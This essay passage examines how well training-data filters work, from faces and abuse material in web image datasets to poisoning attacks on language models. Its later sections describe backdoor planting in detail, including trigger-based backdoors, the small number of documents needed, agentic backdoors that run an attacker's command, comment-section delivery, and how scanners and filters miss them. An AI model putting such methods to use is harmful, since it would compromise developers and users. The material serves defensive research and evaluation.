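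Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection in April 2025. They then ran Rekognition on 100,000 randomly selected images. SCRFD had found at least one face in about 25,000 of these, and Rekognition found one in about 19,000. The researchers looked at all 1,445 images in which Rekognition found a face and SCRFD had found none.

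| What the image showed | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A human face | 854 | 59.1% |
| A drawing or cartoon | 357 | 24.7% |
| Neither (a false detection) | 234 | 16.2% |

A rate of 854 images per 100,000 corresponds to about 109 million images in the full collection. Hong and colleagues give a 95% interval of 100 to 119 million, which they widened slightly because the audit makes several estimates at once. Without the manual check, the estimate would have been about 185 million.

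The interval covers only sampling error. Hong and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, since Rekognition also misses faces. They also checked only 1,445 of the roughly 3,000 images in which Rekognition found more faces than SCRFD, leaving out those in which SCRFD had found at least one face. The projection could also overstate the count, because it covers all 12.8 billion links, and 21.4% of those in the downloaded subset no longer worked.

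The estimate of a hundred million missed images doesn't show that SCRFD did worse on the web than in the curators' test. If SCRFD's precision of 75.9% held for the 25,000 images, about 19,000 of them contained real faces. A sensitivity of 90.5% would then imply that it missed about 2,000 images in the sample, or some 250 million in the collection. The audit found fewer than half as many. Either SCRFD did better than in its test, or Rekognition found only about 43% of the images that SCRFD had missed, far below its published sensitivity. The comparison is rough, partly because the curators may have counted faces rather than images, but the selection effect would produce this kind of drop in Rekognition's sensitivity.

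In the audit, Hong and colleagues also compared 400 single-face images that SCRFD had missed with 400 that it had caught. The missed faces were smaller on average, and their images were darker. Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, although the researchers also found many clear pictures. Rekognition could reveal only the faces it detected, so those that both detectors missed are probably smaller and darker still. How much this matters depends on the definition of harm, because a face that small may not identify anyone.

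Another part of the audit resembled a test with planted items. The researchers searched captions and text within images for full names alongside words about religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and found 139 images with human faces. SCRFD had marked faces in 119 of them, or 86%. The search did not rely on a face detector, so it could find faces that the detectors all miss. But the sample is small, with a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 90%, and pictures of people named in captions are not typical of faces on the web.

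### Known abuse images in LAION-5B

For some content, auditors count only items that someone has already identified. The non-profit LAION filtered LAION-5B, its collection of 5.8 billion links to web images, for child sexual abuse material before releasing it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, still found many hundreds of known instances. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008.

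Thiel relied mainly on hashes, short codes computed from images that investigators can check against lists of known abuse images without looking at the images. The search began with links that LAION's safety classifier had marked as unsafe, so abuse images that the classifier gave low scores were less likely to be included.

Thiel also searched for images that resembled the known ones. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* describes one segment of the dataset in which 27 matches led to 2,773 similar images. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and they produced 88 more matches. The search more than quadrupled the number of matches in that segment, but it could find only images similar to those already found. According to IT World Canada, the Stanford report called its result a "significant undercount" because the hash lists were incomplete, many images had gone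 offline, and the researchers lacked the original reference images.

LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version the following year. LAION (2024) describes taking hashes it had computed in 2023 for the whole collection and matching them against 16.2 million hashes from two child protection organisations and another list from Thiel. The search therefore no longer depended on the safety classifier or on which images were still online. LAION found 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008.

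The lists had large gaps. The two child protection organisations' lists produced 1,129 and 18 matches, so together they account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links. At least 1,089 links, nearly half, matched only Thiel's much shorter list. Some of the gap may come from the method, since the hashes that LAION used match only identical files, so a resized copy of a listed image would not match.

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" because many of the links were probably dead. This is reasonable for working links to material its partners already knew about. But an abuse image that nobody had reported would not be on any list, so 2,236 is closer to a lower bound on all the abuse images the collection linked to. It therefore doesn't refute claims of many thousands of links, although LAION says it does.

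LAION removed far more than the matches, dropping about 65 million other links that combined a high score from its safety classifier with suspicious keywords. This may have removed some unknown abuse images, but LAION chose the score threshold by looking at the known ones. If unknown images tend to score lower, the threshold would miss them. LAION concludes that current filters alone are not reliable enough to guarantee protection.

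### When one classifier chooses the training data and the test

Researchers can also test a model trained on the filtered corpus to see whether it learned the unwanted material. The test can repeat the filter's mistakes if the same classifier selects the test documents. In their November 2026 experiments, Glarou and Jaggi used a medical classifier both to choose which web documents to remove from training and to split the held-out web documents into medical and general test sets. They acknowledge that these sets "may share blind spots" with the selection of training data.

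Suppose the classifier misses forum threads in which patients discuss their symptoms. Those threads stay in the training data, so the model can learn medicine from them. The classifier also misses similar threads among the held-out documents, so they go into the general test set, where good performance counts as useful knowledge retained. The medical test set contains only documents the classifier recognises as medical, and the filter has removed documents like these from training. The results could therefore show a large loss of medical ability and little loss elsewhere, even if the model learned a good deal of medicine from the missed threads.

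Glarou and Jaggi also tested their models on research literature from PubMed and on medical question sets, which their classifier did not select. They describe this coverage as complementary but not exhaustive. These tests check formal medical knowledge, but patients' forum posts look little like research articles or exam questions. To test what the model learned from such posts, someone would have to collect them without the classifier, for example by taking every thread from a set of health forums.

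## Deliberately planted poison

A filter may miss a document by accident, or because the document's author wanted it to. Poisoned content is text that someone places where developers will collect it, so that a model trained on it acquires a behaviour that person wants. The behaviour is often a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Anthropic points out that anyone can publish web pages that may end up in training data. Some people openly want to exploit this, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*.

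Poison may look harmless, whereas a reader can usually tell whether a page is abusive or explains how to make a weapon. In one experiment, the poison consisted of short texts that an honest enthusiast could have written, favouring one car maker, aircraft maker or vaccine over a rival.

### Why no benchmark sensitivity applies

The adjusted count assumes that the filter's error rates are the same on the benchmark set and the corpus, and averaging calibrated scores assumes that the calibration holds on both. Poison can violate both assumptions, because its author can study the filter before choosing the text. A sensitivity of 95% on known poison applies only to attacks that have already been collected. The next attacker can write something different, so poison has no stable distribution from which to draw a benchmark.

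In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how ordinary corpus filters treat planted text. They replaced the readers' comments on archived web pages with planted ones and ran the pages through the published filters for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but also 92.8% of such pages with their original comments. As a poison detector, the pipeline therefore has a Youden's J (sensitivity minus false positive rate) of only 0.017. Nearly all the removals were unrelated to the poison, as expected of filters that weren't designed to find it.

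Knowing how an attack works does not always help defenders stop it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences that inspect or alter the training data, including some that used a full description of the attack, and none reliably stopped it. The experiments covered fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks, but not pretraining.

A document's effect can even depend on the rest of the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a small model on poisoned examples alone. When the trigger was present, it gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much as it had before fine-tuning. When they diluted the poisoned examples to 20% of the set with similar clean ones, the rate rose to 16%. A labeller who judges documents one at a time could not have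 predicted this increase.

### How many documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

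The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the output is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

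Larger models learn from fewer examples, and this might have offset the extra clean text. To check, the researchers trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. The backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, so clean text did little to dilute the poison even when model size stayed the same. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 likewise barely changed the success of a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

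The pretraining runs tested only three amounts of poison, so the minimum for this behaviour could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and other behaviours may need far more. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the post-training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

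Results from 2026 support the idea that the count matters more than the share, at least before post-training. Graf and colleagues trained models on the brand comparisons and measured how far each model's preference shifted towards the planted brand. They set the poison as a share of tokens, but they used about 40 tokens per parameter, so the amounts can be calculated from model size.

| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Shift in preference (percentage points) |
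|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects, even when its share of the data differed by a factor of ten. Most of the effect disappeared in post-training, especially in larger models. At the highest dose, the shift in the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) fell from 19 points to 2.6.

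*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found more persistence with a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent runs an attacker's command on a computer. When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, the backdoor survived clean post-training and grew stronger with model size. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% of those with another.

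With only 2,500 poisoned documents and the weaker trigger, the figure was 1.4% in a single training run. Souly and colleagues produced a much stronger backdoor with a tenth as many documents. Hu and colleagues also kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens, so their experiments do not test whether the required number of poisoned documents stays constant as the corpus grows.

Draganov and colleagues dispute the rule more directly. In their fine-tuning experiments, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. But 40% of each set was poisoned, far more than a few documents per million, and the attack relied on a faint bias spread over many examples rather than a distinct trigger, so I don't expect one rule to cover both kinds of attack.

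The share does matter for a different kind of damage, which is that the model gets worse at predicting clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of the training data and found that this damage grew approximately as a power law in the poisoned share.

### Looking for 250 documents in 400 million

In a corpus of 400 million documents, 250 poisoned ones are a prevalence of 0.625 per million. By the rule of three, a random sample needs about 4.8 million documents for a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. Unlike in ordinary prevalence estimation, the required sample grows with the corpus, staying at about 1.2% of it, because the number of poisoned documents is fixed.

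| Documents in the corpus | Prevalence of 250 poisoned documents | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 6 per million | 480,000 |
| 400 million | 0.6 per million | 4.8 million |
| 4 billion | 0.06 per million | 48 million |

A sample of 60,000 documents from the middle corpus would have less than a 4% chance of including a poisoned one. If all 60,000 were clean, the upper bound on the number of poisoned documents in the corpus would still be 20,000, which is 80 times the number that Souly and colleagues needed.

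These figures also assume that the labeller recognises every poisoned document in the sample. A labeller who recognises only one in ten would need a sample of about 48 million for the middle corpus. False alarms would again outnumber real finds. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 4,800 harmless documents would be flagged, compared with an average of three poisoned ones.

A prevalence estimate can therefore reveal poison that is both common and recognisable. It can also help to predict a general loss of quality, which depends on the poison's share of the corpus. It cannot rule out a backdoor that takes only a few hundred documents, because even a rate just under 1 per 100,000 would leave about 4,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 400 million.

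Filtering can still make an attack harder. If a filter caught 95% of the poison, an attacker would have to get 5,000 documents into the unfiltered corpus for 250 to remain. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, and no sample of practical size could confirm that a filter has it.

### Controlling where the text comes from

Provenance records list where each document came from and when the developer collected it. The developer can use them to narrow down who could have written a text, which is often easier than determining whether the text is poison. If a source turns out to be compromised, the developer can also find every document from it without sampling.

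Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that accept comments without a login, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find recent additions. They detected comment sections on only 3.4% of pages, so removing all comments would probably discard little text, but it would not remove poison from pages that an attacker owns. Hu and colleagues also recommend treating provenance as part of a model's security. Neither study tested whether these measures prevent a backdoor, so the case for them is based on reasoning about how poison enters a corpus.

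Limiting how much any one source contributes works similarly. If a developer accepts at most ten documents from each site, 250 poisoned documents must come from at least 25 sites. The limit should also apply to tokens because, as Anthropic notes, an attacker with a single page could make it longer. But comment sections let one person spread poison across many unrelated sites without exceeding any site's limit. Graf and colleagues estimate that planted comments could reach the final corpus through about 0.13% of crawled pages, which is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3.

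Graf and colleagues ran the one direct test of deduplication, the removal of repeated documents. Adding a document-level deduplication step to their pipeline did not affect how much planted text survived. Two pages with the same planted comment are still different documents, because the comment is a small part of each page.

Rewriting the corpus with a language model removed the signal from text meant to make a model produce nonsense, the behaviour in Souly and colleagues' main experiments. But it preserved about two thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

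### Testing the trained model

A developer can also look for the planted behaviour in the model instead of looking for the poisoned documents. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" partly because attackers must commit to their text before the developer inspects the data and the model. But ordinary tests are not enough to find the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and almost never ran the attacker's command without the trigger.

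In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to see whether a tester could recover the trigger. The tester had the model's weights and knew which behaviour to look for. Methods that searched for the trigger by optimising prompts never found it. Trying candidate strings one at a time identified it wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the real trigger among some 24,000 candidates. This shows that a tester can recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding an unknown phrase of several words.

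Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for models with public weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

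The scanner depends on the model reproducing memorised poison when it generates text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this on a different backdoored model, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

Other audits compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, tested one that searches for content the fine-tuned model repeats and the original model does not produce. Across 216 poisoned models, it detected strong attacks more reliably than weak ones. If the poison was already in the pretraining corpus, both models may have learned the behaviour, and the comparison could miss it.

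## From the amount that remains to a claim about the model

Suppose a developer can show that about 5 documents per 100,000 in a filtered corpus are harmful. This is a fact about text. To conclude that a model trained on the text lacks some dangerous capability or behaviour, the developer needs an argument with five premises:

1. The definition of harmful text covers the hazard.
2. The developer knows the filter's miss rate on this corpus.
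3. The amount that remains is below some level.
4. A model trained on that little does not acquire the capability or behaviour.
5. Nothing restores it later.

If any premise is false, the argument fails. The weaker claim that the model is safer than it would have been without the filter requires only that the filter removed some text that mattered and that the benefit lasts. The same experiment can support this weaker claim and count against the stronger one.

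### Does the definition cover the hazard?

Developers filter out text about a subject to remove an ability, but Rathi and Radford point out that the text about a subject can differ from the text that teaches the ability. Their classifier is designed to detect tokens that carry medical knowledge, whereas an ideal filter would remove the tokens that make a model better at medicine. Some text may do that without being medical. A model might, for instance, learn to reason about doses from chemistry exercises. Such text doesn't count as missed, so it would remain in the corpus even if the residual prevalence were zero.

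They answer that the approximation works in practice. After filtering, their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, which would be surprising if unflagged text taught much medicine. This is good evidence for models of that size, but a much larger model may be able to infer more medicine from neighbouring subjects.

The boundary is harder to draw for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment needs a precise line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and that attempts to draw one usually leave grey areas that people can exploit. They avoided the problem by aiming for a low score on WMDP-Bio. That is reasonable for an experiment, but WMDP-Bio consists of factual questions, and they note that causing real harm may also require other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools.

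### How much is little enough?

A developer can learn the miss rate by labelling a large random sample of the kept documents, but this is expensive when harm is rare. The developer can avoid the expense by filtering so aggressively that the misses hardly matter, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered for this reason. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if the developer sets a very low threshold and trains a model large enough to learn the wanted subjects from the remaining text. Filtering this aggressively causes some loss of performance on everything else.

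Over-filtering reduces the number of misses but doesn't show how many remain, and it can't catch documents that the filter never considers. O'Brien and colleagues' models illustrate both points. Their strong filter removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms. Their weak filter did the same in the main corpus, but in the smaller corpus for the last stage of training it passed those documents to a classifier, which kept about half of them. On a set of 868 biology questions, the resulting models scored 35.4% and 34.0%, a difference well within sampling error. Training on the extra documents therefore added little of the knowledge that the questions tested. But both models trained on every document with fewer than two blocklisted terms, so the comparison can't measure the effect of those documents.

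A developer who knew how much harmful text remained would still need a threshold to compare it with. Nobody has established how much text a model needs to learn a dangerous skill, and the finding that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor covers only one artificial behaviour. The absolute amount can also be large when the share is small. Reflection trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. If 5 in every 100,000 of those tokens were harmful (an invented rate for Beam), the model would have read about 1.2 billion harmful tokens, four times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to teach their filtered models the subject they had removed. A model probably learns less from harmful text scattered through trillions of other tokens than from the same text in concentrated form, but a small share alone does not show that the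 amount is negligible.

Because less harmful text means less capability, any reduction supports the claim that the model is safer, and the remaining amount doesn't have to fall below a particular level. The claim that the model lacks the capability depends on how quickly capability rises as the amount of harmful text increases from zero.

### What filtering did to trained models

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered examples. Their chosen filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so two thirds of the score above chance remained after filtering. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose.

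O'Brien and colleagues reported a larger effect in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They also found that many WMDP-Bio questions can be answered through shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, and three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the answer options alone. The researchers therefore reported results for the remaining 868 questions separately. In another test, they hid the options from the model and measured which answer it assigned the highest probability.

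| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of WMDP-Bio | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

Chance is again 25%. The filters removed about half of the score above chance on the 868 questions, and nearly all of it with the options hidden. The near-total removal may partly reflect how hard the hidden-options format is. Even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so a model with a little knowledge could easily appear to have none.

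The filtered models more likely scored badly because they lacked the knowledge than because the filter had removed texts that resemble exams and left them unfamiliar with the format. O'Brien and colleagues tested the format explanation by training the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them stayed the same.

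All this supports the claim that filtering makes a model less knowledgeable about the target subject, but not that the knowledge is gone. The scores also don't show where the remaining knowledge came from. The models may have learned it from documents that the filter missed, or worked it out from the ordinary biology that the researchers wanted to keep.

Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, provides an example from a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has around three trillion parameters. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that the company reduced the model's hacking ability before publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model scored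 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement.

Moonshot may not have filtered the pretraining corpus at all. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as having the same base as its predecessor and differing mainly in post-training. If Moonshot removed material only in post-training, the base model kept whatever it had already learned about hacking. Another possible explanation for the high score is harder to fix. The ability to find and exploit bugs may come largely from being good at programming. In that case, the definition of harmful content doesn't cover the hazard, and the model would still be good at hacking even if a filter caught every document about cyberattacks.

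### Models trained on a known remainder

To find out what a model learns from the documents a filter misses, researchers need a corpus in which they know exactly how much unwanted text is left. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made one from simple children's stories. They had a language model translate the stories from English into Spanish and treated Spanish as the unwanted content. Because they knew the language of every story, they could leave a chosen share of the Spanish in the training data. They then trained models with 64 million parameters and measured their loss on Spanish text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less accurately.

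The model's loss on Spanish text fell quickly when even a few Spanish stories stayed in the training data, and a filter that caught 99% of them did noticeably worse than a perfect one. A model learns more from the first leftover text than from the same amount added later. When a developer improves a filter's sensitivity from 95% to 99%, the amount of unwanted text therefore falls by four fifths, but what the model learns from it falls by less.

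Spanish made up more than half of the original corpus, so even 1% of it was about 7 million tokens. The same percentage of a rare subject would be far fewer. Any Spanish sentence also teaches some Spanish, whereas a particular dangerous laboratory method may appear in only a handful of documents. The steep curve is a reason to doubt that small remainders are harmless, but it can't provide a threshold for biology.

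Rathi and Radford found a similar curve for medicine. They took the labels from their best token classifier, flipped some of them at random, and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting text. Before any flipping, the classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping a tenth of its labels would raise this to about 19%.

They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which compares the filtered model with an unfiltered one that predicts medical text equally badly. A slowdown of 100 means that the unfiltered model needed only a hundredth of the training compute. Without added errors, token filtering caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 in their largest model, and document filtering caused one of about 30. Adding errors reduced the slowdown along a power law. A small increase in the error rate reduced it most when the rate was low and made little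 difference once the rate was high.

In both experiments the researchers chose the errors at random, so the leftover text resembled the rest of the unwanted text. Real filters miss unusual documents. A page that barely mentions the subject may teach a model almost nothing, while a clear explanation in everyday words may teach it more than the average research paper. The curves could therefore be too high or too low for a real filter with the same miss rate.

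Model size is another complication. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with size, making filtering relatively more effective, but the filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, just more slowly than the unfiltered ones. They also warn that the trend in the slowdown could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through. Shilov and colleagues similarly argue from the poisoning experiments that if the number of documents needed stays roughly constant as corpora grow, larger models need more accurate filters for the same protection.

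### Making the misses matter less

Shilov and colleagues' main proposal, selective gradient masking, tries to limit the damage from missed documents. It sets aside a small part of the model for the unwanted subject:

- When the model trains on a document labelled as unwanted, only the reserved part changes.
- When it trains on a document confidently labelled as harmless, the reserved part is switched off.
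- When it trains on any other document, the whole model can change.
- After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

The method helps with unlabelled Spanish because, once the reserved part has begun to specialise, this text mostly changes that part too. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the finished model had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

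They also tried to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, their method left the model worse at biology than filtering out biology articles did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environment articles. The method needed about 6% more compute. If it works in large models, developers could tolerate much more uncertainty about the miss rate. The evidence so far comes from models thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones, and the method still needs a classifier that finds a good part of the unwanted text.

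### Knowledge and behaviour

The link between the remaining text and the trained model seems much weaker for toxic text than for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on corpora filtered for toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on unfiltered text. They also attacked two models from one of these studies, each with 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by further training, and it was substantially easier to corrupt with a prompt containing examples of harmful answers.

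They suggest that filtering works against knowledge, which is precise and comes from few documents, but not against propensities such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. A model can produce abuse after training on little of it. Rathi and Radford add that a model trained on text filtered for toxicity has still been trained on the offensive words in other contexts. Because it has been trained on fewer toxic examples, it may be worse at recognising toxicity when a developer later trains it to refuse.

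This is still a hypothesis, based mostly on small models. If it is right, even an accurate estimate of the remaining toxic text is weak evidence of how toxic the model will be, and the argument fails at the fourth premise however well the developer establishes the others.

Filtering can also affect later safety training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on token-filtered text, with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder, refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and answered other questions normally. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

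### What can restore the capability

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further on the text that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with 305 million tokens from the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text.

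O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is very many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the scarcity of good data to be a bigger obstacle, since the WMDP dataset and tests cost over $200,000 to make. This is a fair point about expert-written material, but filtering a corpus leaves the original documents on the web, and a classifier that can find them for removal can also be used to collect them.

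Other experiments give very different figures for how quickly a filtered model catches up.

| Study | Subject removed | Model parameters | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology articles removed | Biology | 254 million | 85 million |
| Shilov and colleagues, related subjects also removed | Biology | 254 million | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Medicine | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million |
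| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | Medicine | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million |

Much of the gap between 85 million and 0.10 million probably comes from the choice of test. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on Wikipedia, whose version in their study contains about 137 million tokens of biology. Their filtered model had to train on more than half as much biology as the filter had removed before it caught up. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on general web pages but used PubMed research literature for both further training and testing. Their filtered model could improve quickly just by learning the style of research articles, so 0.10 million tokens may greatly understate how much training it takes to relearn medicine. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" means little unless the developer also states what the model is fine-tuned on and which ability it has to regain.

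The last row of the table adds active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. This multiplied the tokens needed by 20 at the largest size and by 3 at the smallest. They argue that filtering alone is only a proxy for what a model will learn, because it gives no direct signal about how the model should perform on the unwanted subject.

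Someone can also restore missing knowledge without changing the weights, by putting it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the models were trained further and then given the abstract with each question.

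In reply, O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can give the model a search tool could use the tool directly, so the model adds little. That is true when the answer is in a single abstract. The argument is less convincing when the model can read hundreds of papers, reconcile them and plan the work, because the model then contributes much more than the facts it looked up. A model's ignorance after filtering is therefore best understood as an obstacle for people who can't find or supply the information themselves.

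Later training by the developer is a further risk. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by also training models on false statements about biological threats. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions. Whatever the reason, a developer who tests the model before such training can't assume that the result still holds afterwards.

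### Testing the model directly

Many steps lie between a corpus estimate and a trained model, so there is a strong case for skipping the estimate and testing the model. The test reflects everything that affected the model, including documents the filter missed and abilities the model inferred from harmless text. Chen and colleagues had to train models to learn which of their filters worked, because the classifier that scored best on labelled documents did worse in use. If a good test can measure a specific capability, its result is much better evidence than any count of documents.

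The usual reply is that tests cover only what their designers include. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scores 39.9%, 34.7% or 24.4% depending on which biology questions they use and how they ask them. They also say that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on what a model could do in the worst case, since a cleverer attacker might extract more. Tests can also miss a backdoor if they don't include the right trigger, or dangerous knowledge that nobody thought to test for.

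A test can also miss the same hazards the filter misses. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP papers as examples for their filter, including papers on which the benchmark's questions were based. The filter should work best on this material, so a low WMDP score is weaker evidence about hazards those papers don't cover.

A practical advantage of the corpus estimate is that the developer can make it before paying for training. A model test comes afterwards, and if it shows that the filter failed, the developer has to train again or rely on safeguards added later. Testing small trial models first only partly solves this problem. Rathi and Radford couldn't use exam questions on most of their small models, because even the versions trained on unfiltered data were too weak to score above chance. They had to measure how well the models predicted text, which is a less direct sign of ability.

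A test of one model also cannot show that filtering made it safer. That requires a comparison with a model trained the same way on unfiltered data. Chen et al. and O'Brien et al. could train such a model at their scale, but few developers would train a second frontier model on dangerous text just for comparison.

Sampling the corpus and testing the model are most useful when their results disagree, because a developer with only one result couldn't tell that there was anything to investigate. If a careful sample finds almost no harmful text but the model still does well on the test, either the definition of harmful text is too narrow or the model can infer what was filtered out. If the sample finds plenty of harmful text but the model does badly, the text may be useless to an attacker or the test may contain the wrong questions.

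### What developers disclose

The Beam report, published in November 2026, shows how differently a developer can treat quality filtering and safety filtering. Reflection gives the number of tokens left after each stage of quality filtering. Its English web text, for example, shrank from 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. Reflection also compares its quality classifier with a stronger model's judgements on a sample of ordinary web pages. Given one page that the stronger model judged worth keeping and one that it did not, the classifier ranks them correctly 95% of the time.

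Reflection describes the safety filtering in a single paragraph without figures. It adds that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which implies that Beam's corpus had no filter specifically for subjects such as biological weapons.

This doesn't undermine Reflection's own safety claim, which is based on tests of the trained model rather than on the filter. The company rates Beam's effect on four large-scale risks, including biological weapons and hacking, as "Limited" compared with similar open models. A developer would need a miss rate if it cited filtering as the reason that a model lacks a capability.

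O'Brien and colleagues publish much more, including their classifier's threshold, the share of documents removed and the blocklist's performance on test documents. They withhold the removed documents as a precaution. That makes sense for the documents, and perhaps for a complete blocklist, since people could learn from it which words to avoid. But precaution is a poor reason to withhold a miss rate, because knowing that a filter misses 5% or 30% of harmful documents would hardly help someone get past it.

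The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the template that the European Commission issued in July 2025, developers describe in general terms the measures they took to remove illegal content. They don't have to report a miss rate or estimate how much remains. Much dangerous knowledge is legal to publish, so a developer could complete the template without mentioning a filter for it.

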